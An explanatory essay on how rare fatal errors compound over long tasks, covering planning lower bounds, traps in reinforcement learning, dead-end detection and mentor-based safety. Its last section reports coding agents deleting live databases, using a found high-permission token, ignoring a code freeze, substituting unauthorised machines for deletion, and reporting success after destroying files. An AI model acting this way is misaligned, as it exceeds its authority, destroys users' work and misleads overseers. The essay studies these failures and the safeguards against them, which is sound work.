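Even a very low rate of fatal errors adds up over a long task. If each decision independently has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of surviving n decisions is 0.999^n. That chance is 96% for 40 decisions, falls below half at 693, and is 37% for 1,000. To survive 1,000 decisions with 99% probability, the agent would need a fatal error rate of about one in 100,000 per decision.

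Suppose two agents each make 1,000 decisions, earn one point for each good one, and err 0.1% of the time. The first misses one point for each error and carries on, so it can expect 999 points. The second earns nothing more after an error, so it can expect about 632. Both agents would score 99.9% on a test that marks individual decisions, but the second loses about 368 times as many points.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, prove a general bound with the same pattern. Suppose a task has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each. If every choice costs less than δ, except for a share of at most ζ that may cost anything, the total loss is at most

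Hδ + ζH(H + 1)/2

The loss from small errors grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the loss from rare large errors grows with the square of the length. For the agent whose errors are fatal, the upper bound on the loss is about 500 points. The actual loss is lower, at 368 points, because the agent can fail fatally only once.

The share of tasks that succeed depends heavily on whether errors are independent. If 1% of tasks carry a 10% risk at every decision and the rest carry none, the average risk per decision is 0.1%, but about 99% of tasks succeed even when tasks are long. Testers therefore need to run whole tasks, because the error rate per decision doesn't determine how many tasks the agent will complete.

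### When good value features still leave an exponential search

So far we have assumed that the agent already has an estimate. Several lower bounds concern how many actions it must try, in the environment or in a simulator, to find a good one. They assume that the agent is given useful features, which are d numbers describing each state or action, and that a weighted sum of these numbers gives the value. The agent has to find the weights. Without features, planning H steps ahead with A actions can take on the order of A^H simulator queries, and features do not always reduce this to a manageable number.

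*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes a tree with two actions per state, where one leaf has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. A single wrong action on the path to that leaf puts the reward out of reach for the rest of the attempt. The agent has to try essentially every leaf to find the one with the reward.

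The features are random lists of numbers, chosen so that any two states have almost unrelated lists. If the agent uses the rewarded path's own features as weights, the weighted sum comes out near 1 on that path and near 0 everywhere else. So weights that estimate every value within δ do exist, but the features give no hint of what they are until the agent finds the path. The agent needs at least on the order of

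min(2^H, e^(dδ²/16))

attempts. For a tree with 30 levels and 33,000 features, estimates can be within 0.1 of every true value, and the search still takes hundreds of millions of attempts. This holds even if the agent knows exactly where each action leads.

The same problem is exponentially hard only because the player must learn the estimate. If someone supplies the weights, a player without search reaches the reward every time, because the right action is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and an error of 0.1 is well below half that gap.

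*Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows how accurate features must be for efficient learning in problems without chance. Their error can be no more than roughly the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, divided by the square root of the features' dimension. With a gap of 1 and a dimension of 10,000, the limit is about 0.01, whereas an error below 0.5 is enough to choose correctly once the estimates are finished.

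Planning can still require exponentially many simulator queries when the features can represent the optimal values exactly. In the construction by Weisz and colleagues, some weighting of the d features gives the exact value of every action under optimal play, but the number of actions grows exponentially with d. One action is best in every state, and at the start it beats all others by at least 0.25. The planner can search for it by trying actions one by one, which takes exponentially many tries, or by comparing outcomes at the end of the task, where the differences are exponentially small and random rewards obscure them. Either way, the number of queries grows exponentially with d or the length of the task.

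The random rewards are essential. If nothing is random and the features are exact, each run either goes as predicted or gives a new equation for the unknown weights, and d independent equations determine all the weights.

Having few actions can also help. In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) prove that, for a fixed number of actions, a polynomial number of simulator queries is enough in several settings. But their bound grows with (dH/δ)^A, where d is the number of features, H the number of steps, A the number of actions and δ the acceptable loss. For 100 features, 100 steps, 30 actions and an acceptable loss of 0.1, that expression is 10^150, so the guarantee has little practical value for a game like chess. They also show that planning can still require exponentially many queries with far fewer actions than in the earlier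 construction.

*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about computing time when the features fit the values of only some policies. The result relies on a standard complexity assumption and lets the agent use a simulator.

These are worst cases, designed to give no useful hints along the way. Chess offers more hints, because a move that exposes the king often looks dangerous long before mate. Du and colleagues interpret the difficulty as not knowing which states to learn from. An agent that can watch an expert avoids much of it, since the expert's games visit the right states. Training on the results of search provides similar guidance, as long as the search finds the narrow path.

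### Will scale close the gap?

Larger networks trained on more data make fewer mistakes, so they might outgrow the problem. The theory partly supports this. Estimates don't have to be perfect, because any error below half the gap is harmless. Kolomeytsev also proves that the expected loss goes to zero as data grow for one idealised training procedure, which draws fresh examples from a distribution that covers the relevant states and compares actions using exact scores.

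Ordinary training doesn't meet those conditions. A one-in-a-billion state appears about once in a billion training positions, and ten times as much data adds only about nine more examples. The larger network may not need more examples if it learns a general rule, such as how to count a ring's liberties. But KataGo kept losing to new rings, which is evidence against relying on more of the same data. Those losses don't show what a much larger or differently trained network would do.

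Long tasks require very low rates of fatal error, and reaching them through scale alone takes much more training. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times as much training halves the rate of fatal errors. Reducing it from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would then take over four million times as much training. A lookahead that reliably finds most of those errors before the agent acts could take far less compute. If more reliable agents are also given longer tasks, they have more chances to make a fatal error, which offsets part of the gain.

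With more scale, a network will probably learn to avoid many traps that are common in training or follow a rule it can learn. Scale helps much less against an opponent who searches for the network's remaining errors.

### Features to measure

The features in the table make one another more harmful. For example, a high critical rate causes little loss if the agent can undo its moves, and a rare state does little harm if its value is close to that of its neighbours.

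| Feature | How to measure it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Critical rate (share of other moves that throw away a win) | Evaluate every legal move with exact tables, or with a deep search where none exist | Look for proven losses, and check that more search improves decisions |
| Low local similarity | Compare the true values of states one or two moves apart | Search to real end states, or give the network an exact calculation as input |
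| Length of the forced line | Deepen a minimax search until it finds the loss, and record accuracy by length | Search at least one ply further than the line, following forcing moves first |
| Width of the escape | Count the safe moves at each step until the danger has passed | Search longer when few moves are safe, and prefer states with several safe moves |
| Rarity in training | Compare how often a kind of state occurs in training and in use | Add such states to training, and search when a state is unfamiliar |
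| An opponent who steers | Train an attacker against a fixed copy of the system, at several search budgets | Search for the opponent's best reply instead of an average one, then retrain and attack again |
| Irreversibility | Test in a simulator whether the agent can return to the earlier state, and at what cost | Check the consequences before acting, and keep a way back where possible |

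## Irreversible states in planning and reinforcement learning

A chess program can check the consequences of a move because the rules of chess specify exactly what every move does. A robot, or a program that recommends medical treatment, often has to learn what its actions do by taking them. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn this way, from the rewards that follow their actions. Such an agent can do permanent damage before it has any evidence of the danger, even when it has no opponent.

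### Dead ends, irreversible actions and traps

An irreversible action makes it impossible to return to the earlier state, and a dead end is a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal. In reinforcement learning theory, a trap is a state from which the agent cannot achieve good long-run reward. This is a broader category than the forced losses of chess.

Breaking a vase is irreversible, but it leads to a dead end only if the agent's task requires the vase, and to a trap only if much of the agent's later reward depends on it. A department that spends its annual budget by June has reached a dead end for a project it must pay for in October, but it isn't in a trap, because new money arrives in January. A Sokoban player who pushes a box into a corner has reached a dead end, unless the corner is a target or the level has a spare box. The player can escape by restarting the level, but an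 agent that gets only one attempt is in a trap.

*PACE* (2026) contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, where the player can undo every move. A bad sequence of moves there only wastes time.

Rewarding an agent for keeping its actions reversible doesn't always help. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) tested a bonus for keeping the starting state reachable. The agent with this bonus walked around a vase that an ordinary agent broke. In another small world, a box stood in the way, and the agent lost the bonus however it moved the box, so it took the fastest route and pushed the box into a corner. When the bonus was instead for keeping possible future tasks achievable, the agent pushed the box to a place where it could still move it. But this second bonus made the agent interfere with sushi that it should have left alone, unless the researchers also compared the agent's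 options with those it would have had under a baseline policy.

Much of the theory avoids these problems by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy can eventually get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) objects that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly. Its method explores only with policies that are guaranteed to be safe, even if better ones exist.

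### Two doors

Suppose an agent must choose between two identical doors. One leads to a place where it earns a point at every step forever, and the other to a place where it earns nothing and can never leave. The agent can't tell from past experience which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

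If the agent opens the left door with probability p, it fails with probability p when the left door is fatal and 1 − p when the right door is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no rule can guarantee better odds than a coin toss. Over 1,000 steps, in one of the two cases, the agent's expected score is at least about 500 points lower than that of an agent that knows which door is safe.

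Theorists call this shortfall regret. They usually want it to be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero. Once the agent has gone through the fatal door, its regret grows by one point at every step. If the agent could walk out again, it would lose only a step or two to its ignorance.

Better estimates or deeper lookahead can't solve this problem. A network trained equally on both cases would value each door at half the maximum, which is correct on average, and a planner with the same information would calculate the same value. Staying outside avoids the fatal room but gives up all the reward. The agent needs information from somewhere else, such as a window, experience with similar doors, or a person who has been inside.

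Kosoy (2019) notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that traps can rule out sublinear regret even if the agent knows its environment is one of a finite number of possibilities. Theoretical guarantees therefore usually assume either that no mistake is fatal or that the agent may make many fatal mistakes in training.

### Optimality after a fatal mistake

One response is to set a weaker standard of optimality. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent needs to do this only on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

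Both definitions measure the agent's performance from whatever state it has reached. An agent behind the fatal door counts as optimal, since every policy does equally badly there. Lattimore and Hutter point this out themselves and think it is probably unavoidable when agents have to learn in such environments.

Even this lenient standard cannot always be met. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, if the discounting is also computable. In the first environment of their proof, going up always gives a reward of ½ and going down gives none, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of downs. A second environment is identical until then, but afterwards a long enough run of downs unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down. The agent never makes that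 run, so it never discovers the difference, and its value stays at least ¼ below the best possible. Weakly optimal policies exist for the usual kind of discounting, but no computer could run them.

The proof does not apply to agents that explore at random. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe Inq, an agent that explores at random times, more often when it expects to learn more. There is no time after which Inq is guaranteed to have stopped trying long runs of downs. It is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, as long as it looks only a bounded distance into the future.

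A year later, the same researchers showed how dangerous this is in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). They assume that the true environment never lets an agent receive close to the maximum reward forever, and prove that any event will then either happen to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or become permanently inaccessible to it. One such event is the agent's own destruction. If it becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself.

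The agent can't stop exploring because it can't rule out that more exploration would lead to maximum reward forever. Even after it has tried something dangerous ten times, some computable environment that fits everything it has seen gives that reward on the eleventh attempt, so the agent has to try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

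The theorem describes what happens in the limit to agents that rule out no computable environment. A practical agent with narrower assumptions can explore for a while and then stop. AIXI, an idealised agent that weights all computable environments by how plausible it initially considers them, may also decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. This prevents it from being asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given their result.

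AIXI's caution depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and suggests adding exploration through Thompson sampling. In this method, the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were real.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret if the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets certain conditions. If recovery isn't possible, even a policy that maximises discounted reward can have linear regret, because discounting can make a short-term gain look worth a permanent loss. Where mistakes can be fatal, adding exploration to correct a bad prior can destroy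 the agent.

### Learning to recognise dead ends

An agent can sometimes learn about dead ends from records of what happened to others. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a medical dead end as a state in which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Death may still be many hours away, so a short lookahead could miss the danger. The same difficulty arises in Sokoban, where a player with a stuck box can keep moving without penalty.

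Fatemi and colleagues train two networks on past cases. For the first, a death counts as −1 and everything else as 0, with no discounting. If its estimate Q_D(s,a) is exact, then −Q_D(s,a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a in state s, assuming the best possible treatment from then on. In a dead end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. The second network does the same for recovery, which counts as +1, and serves as a check. A policy π then has to satisfy

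π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a)

If a treatment has an 80% probability of leading to a dead end or immediate death, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This limit is weak on its own, because a policy that chose such a treatment 20% of the time at each of ten decisions in a row would have more than an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death. However, the method only needs to identify treatments that end badly, which is easier than finding the best treatment when doctors can't experiment.

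The researchers applied it to records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. Each four-hour step had 25 possible combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. In patients held out from training, the networks gave a red flag to more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. They identified 2.7% of non-survivors as already in a dead end 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

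Survivors outnumbered non-survivors by about nine to one, so a low false-positive rate can still produce many false flags relative to correct ones. If every patient in the test group had a record of at least 48 hours, the 48-hour figures would correspond to about eight correct flags and five false ones. A red flag is also far from proof of a dead end, because the threshold for the death network was −0.25, whereas a true dead end has a value of −1.

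Fatemi and colleagues also compared 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors around the time of their first flag. The groups' scores were similar before the flag and diverged afterwards, and both groups had received treatments that the networks rated clearly below the best fifth of the options. The researchers conclude that better treatments were available, but they rely on the networks' own ratings, and nobody gave these patients the alternatives. Doctors may have chosen aggressive treatment because they noticed a decline that the data didn't capture. The study included no patients from another hospital, and no clinicians reviewed its suggestions. The researchers warn against using the flags to deny anyone treatment.

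Estimates of danger can also be too pessimistic. A learner new to driving would crash from many positions that a good driver could handle, so a network that predicts crashes under the learner's current policy will mark those positions as dead ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) avoids this by estimating the danger under the safest possible policy. Safe states then have a danger value of 0. If a crash follows within H steps of entering a dead end, every dead end has a value of at least γ^(H−1), where γ is the discount factor used for danger. Exact estimates would therefore completely separate safe states from dead ends. If the agent can learn these estimates accurately, it can explore more states without becoming less safe.

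### Estimating whether an action can be undone

An agent may be able to tell from the order of events whether an action is reversible. If intact vases always come before broken ones in its experience, it can infer that breaking a vase can't be undone. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a method based on this idea that doesn't require anyone to label irreversible actions. As *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it, a network learns to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse.

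The order of events is imperfect evidence of reversibility, though. If a robot always goes from the kitchen to the hall and never back, the trip would seem irreversible even if the robot could return. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticises the method for comparing states only within a fixed time window, so it can miss long ways back, and for using the same cut-off for all situations. It instead keeps a running estimate of reversibility based on the agent's experience, with an adjustable horizon, and adds an explicit rollback to an earlier state. Rollback is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot cannot use it to restore a broken vase.

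The agent in *When to Ask for Help* uses a reversibility estimate to decide when it needs a person to intervene. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent can also ask a human to bring it back from an irreversible state. This works only if a person can reverse what happened, for example by turning over a robot that is lying on its back, so it would not help a robot at the bottom of a lake. Researchers are starting to measure the problem more systematically, and *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) treats reversibility as a separate dimension in tests of agents that learn without resets.

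### A learned fear of catastrophe

Even an agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe may later forget how. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this in deep Q-networks, which learn to predict the value of each action (*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, 2016). As the agent gets better at avoiding the danger, fewer of its training examples show what happens there. Eventually the network's estimates drift, and the agent has the accident again and relearns to avoid it. A large penalty for accidents doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has no effect once the training data no longer contains examples of them.

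One demonstration of the problem used a game in which a player moves left or right on a hill. The player earns more the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. A network trained on the game soon learned to turn back in time. With further training, it switched to always moving right and fell off.

Their remedy is a separate fear network, which predicts the probability F(s) of a catastrophe within the next few steps. Half its training examples come from the steps before past catastrophes and half from safer moments, so dangerous states never disappear from its training. The main network then learns from the target

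r + max Q(s′,a′) − λ · F(s′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and λ sets how much fear counts.

The player on the hill stopped falling within 14 runs with the fear network. Showing the ordinary network more examples of catastrophes had not helped. The fear network also reduced lost lives in the Atari game *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* it raised the score without making the agent much safer.

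A warning about dead ends helps only if it comes before the agent has entered one. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, some runs with a five-step warning still had many accidents, because by then it was too late to save the pole. The experiments therefore used a 20-step warning.

Lipton and colleagues prove that fear reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. If that policy visits danger states with probability at most ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an accurate fear network reduces the average reward per step by at most λε. On the hill, λ was 40, so even ε = 0.01 would allow a loss of 0.4. The guarantee is therefore weak for jobs that require working close to danger, such as surgery. The method also needs examples of catastrophes, so an agent that can't survive its first one has to get them from a simulator or from others.

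### Asking a mentor

An agent facing the two doors would benefit from asking someone who knows which one is safe. Kosoy proved a regret bound for an agent that can hand decisions to an adviser, assuming finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. The adviser must take only safe actions and have some chance of choosing the best one, but otherwise needn't be good at the task. The agent's average regret goes to zero as it gives more and more weight to the distant future.

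Cohen and colleagues removed the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor act, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the rate at which it defers to the mentor goes to zero. The proof assumes that Mentee considers the true environment and the mentor's true policy possible from the start, and that it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own and generalises badly.

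In one test, Mentee acted on a 10×10 grid where a fifth of the squares contained traps, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever once entered. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor choose about 7% of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor. It also earned more than Inq and two other agents, which explored on their own until they fell into traps. All four agents used Monte Carlo tree search to plan six steps ahead, and their models gave each unknown square a 25% chance of containing a trap. Lookahead with a model that included traps didn't protect the agents whose exploration rules still sent them into unknown squares.

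*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines how much help an agent needs. In its setting, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The paper proves that, in general, an agent that asks for help at a rate that falls to zero is almost certain to fail in the worst case, even if its mentor is perfectly safe.

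The proof divides situations into many sections, and knowing which of two actions is safe in one section doesn't help an agent choose in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and each wrong action has an average 0.0025% chance of being fatal. An agent that has asked about only 1,000 sections has to guess in the other 9,000. It will make about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of surviving them all is about one in 80,000.

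The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It usually takes the action that is its best guess at what the mentor would do, but it asks the mentor if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the rate of asking goes to zero.

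In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. After T steps, up to a constant factor, the regret compared with the mentor is at most

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ)

Here n is the number of quantities that describe a state, d measures the complexity of the mentor's possible policies, and σ is smaller when an adversary can concentrate more on particular states. L limits how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations become less similar. The number of questions grows with the same power of T. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this standard compares the agent's states with those the mentor would have reached, so an agent that has gone through the fatal door cannot meet it just by acting as well as possible from there.

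The guarantee is barely sublinear. Leaving out other factors, the average regret and the rate of asking fall in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe the state. After a million steps, that factor is 3% if n is 1, but still 53% if n is 10. With n at 10, it would take 10^44 steps to reach 1%. Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest giving the agent some data to start with.

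The assumption about similarity is the hardest to accept in environments with traps. It requires advice for one state to be nearly as good in a similar one, which is often untrue in chess. Plaut and colleagues answer that similarity depends on how the states are described. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, a good description would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. That is true, but such a description already contains much of the knowledge the agent lacks. Their algorithm needs only accurate distances between states, not the description itself. But if the agent's network mistook a trap for a familiar safe state, it would get those distances wrong, and the agent wouldn't ask for advice.

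### When the planner's model leaves out the danger

Lookahead can reveal a catastrophe only if the planner's model includes it. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for arriving and loses one point per step. It can take a 20-step path or a 5-step shortcut across an old drain cover, which gives way in 5% of crossings. A fall destroys the robot and subtracts 1,000 points. The table shows the expected results when the planner assumes different probabilities of a fall.

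| Probability of a fall in the model | Shortcut | Long path | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no falls in the model) | 95 | 80 | Shortcut |
| 5% (the true rate) | 40 | 80 | Long path |
| 14% (a cautious estimate) | −57 | 80 | Long path |

With the first model, the planner sends the robot over the cover. Searching a hundred times as many action sequences would not change this choice, because the robot arrives safely in all of them. If the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, extra trials only increase the share of visits that go to the shortcut.

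A planner that learns from experience can easily end up with this model. If the robot's developers recorded 20 crossings, there is a 36% chance that they saw no falls. The robot can't correct the model later, because the first fall destroys the robot. The chance that it falls within its next 20 crossings is 64%.

In this case, an agent without search could make the better choice. A value estimate trained on the results of many earlier robots would reflect their falls and rate the shortcut at about 40. A planner that simulates the crossing and applies the same estimate on the far side loses that information, because the estimate is high for a robot that has already crossed. Planners also favour actions they overestimate, so the route they choose is more likely than a random route to have a danger that the model omits.

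A more cautious planner can allow for what its data might have missed. After 20 crossings without a fall, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, the 95% upper confidence bound. At that rate, the long path is clearly better. The shortcut is worth taking only if the probability of a fall is below about 1.4%, and establishing that with the same confidence would take nearly 220 safe crossings. The planner also has to know that a fall is possible and roughly how bad it would be, which it can't learn from any number of safe crossings. If the robot is too valuable to risk on those crossings, the evidence has to come from cheaper robots, a realistic simulator or someone who can inspect the cover.

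## Language-model agents and irreversible actions

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file, sending a message or making a payment, and reads each result before choosing the next. Most mistakes by these agents do little harm, but a few cause permanent loss, and the actions that cause it can look almost the same as harmless ones. For example, the command that deletes a live database may differ from the one that deletes a test database only in an identifier.

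### Quick actions and written reasoning

A language model needs one network pass to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If an agent writes a command without reasoning first, the command is an amortised estimate, much like a chess network's move, although it takes several passes. These quick choices are improving. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can complete many more tasks than its predecessors with its reasoning switched off.

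An agent can look ahead by reasoning in writing about what an action will do. It can also do a dry run, in which a tool lists the effects of a command without running it, or try the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't damage anything outside.

A chess search computes each new position from the rules of the game, but an agent that reasons in writing predicts a command's effects with the same network that proposed the command. If the network mistakes a live database for a spare copy, its reasoning will probably start from the same mistake. Longer reasoning is then unlikely to correct it, just as averaging a million leaf evaluations doesn't remove an error they all share.

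Reasoning can still help by bringing in a fact that the network had available but didn't use, such as a warning earlier in the conversation. It can also lead the agent to look something up, which adds information from outside the network.

Dry runs and sandboxes are closer to chess search, because real software computes the result. But they can't reveal facts that the software doesn't contain. A dry run can show that a command will delete a database, but not whether anyone needs it. A test is also unsafe if it can reach real files. In August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the test itself deleted the files.

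### Three incidents

Early in 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), describes how a command from the agent wiped the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. The recovery snapshots were lost too. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent had advised against putting both sites on the same infrastructure. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real and erase the live ones instead of duplicates.

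The command used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems. Terraform can preview its changes before making them, but Grigorev had let the agent run both the preview and the step that applies the changes. One commenter in a forum thread about the incident (dsr12, *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, 2026) objected that the two steps are separate so that someone can check the plan before applying it.

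A preview of the deletion would have listed the database, and a person who recognised it could have stopped the deletion. The agent might have read the same list as confirmation, because it had the wrong information about what was live. More reasoning from that information wouldn't have helped. The agent needed to check the systems themselves, for example by looking for recent activity in the database. Grigorev eventually got the data back.

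In the second case, also from 2026, the missing fact was easier to find. An agent working for the company PocketOS hit a credentials problem in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found an access token with broad permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the hosting company. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used the API, the interface for programs, which deleted the volume immediately.

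The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the guess would have been easy to test. A read-only query could probably have shown where the volume was in use. The API documentation also warned that the call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data", a line that a Railway employee quoted to another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026). However, a different page described the 48-hour window, and the employee had to explain that it didn't apply to the API. An agent that read only that page would have concluded that it could undo the deletion. Railway later recovered the database.

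In the third case, OpenAI investigated a handful of user reports in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. On many computers, the HOME variable holds the location of the user's personal files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model had usually tried to point HOME to a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox.

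Printing the location just before deleting it would have taken a fraction of a second and exposed the error. Longer reasoning about the plan might have missed the error, because deleting a temporary directory is sensible. The sandbox could have prevented the loss even if the agent had checked nothing.

Some agents take irreversible actions even when they already have the information they need to avoid them. Fortune (2025) reports that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent all such changes. The loss affected data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent had already been told not to make changes, so looking ahead would have added little. Software that blocked changes during the freeze would have prevented the deletion.

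Adversa AI, a security company, counts nine public cases of data destruction by coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026. More have followed. In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. Such reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without trouble.

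### Tests of destructive actions

Laboratories test whether agents avoid damage by giving them tasks in which it is easy to cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a user's changes and data in a workspace and checked whether the agent completed its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models, scored 0.83 for avoiding damage, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The smallest model, Luna, scored 0.73. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44.

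Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model differently. The researchers took coding sessions that contained a destructive action, returned to an earlier point in each, and let a model choose again. A second language model judged whether the new action was destructive. According to *Claude Code*, hugobowne's notes on the results, the older Claude Opus 4.6 acted destructively in roughly 40–48% of cases and Mythos Preview in 15–25%. These rates are high because the researchers selected sessions that had already gone wrong.

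The GPT-6 Astra tests come closest to a controlled comparison of safeguards. OpenAI placed agents in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but every task could be completed safely. It tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. The table shows how often the agents caused outcomes they should have avoided.

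| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol, even though the network stayed the same. Sol could evidently stop before a payment but often didn't unless its instructions covered the case. Astra did better than Sol without any policy, so training can also teach much of this caution. The policy didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, perhaps because an agent that doesn't recognise a leak has no reason to ask about it.

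Independent researchers have found similar lapses. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. In one task, the instructions were to archive a single file and then permanently delete everything in the documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. In another task, the same model tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account didn't have enough money. A test that checked only the final balance would have counted this as safe.

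To estimate a rate closer to ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tool responses, and had each model produce the next turn. A monitoring model flagged actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns (about one in 740) and 34 of Astra's (about one in 1,600). If tasks were independent, the chance of at least one such action in 1,000 tasks would be about 74% for Sol and 47% for Astra. Many of these actions are reversible, so the rate of permanent damage must be lower.

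### When more reasoning doesn't help

No laboratory seems to have published a test comparing the same agent's destructive actions with and without reasoning. The evidence is indirect, and some of it suggests that extra reasoning can make an agent more likely to overreach.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, and suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is one cause. Instructions that emphasise persistence can strengthen the effect. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete remote machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes and removed working files, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost.

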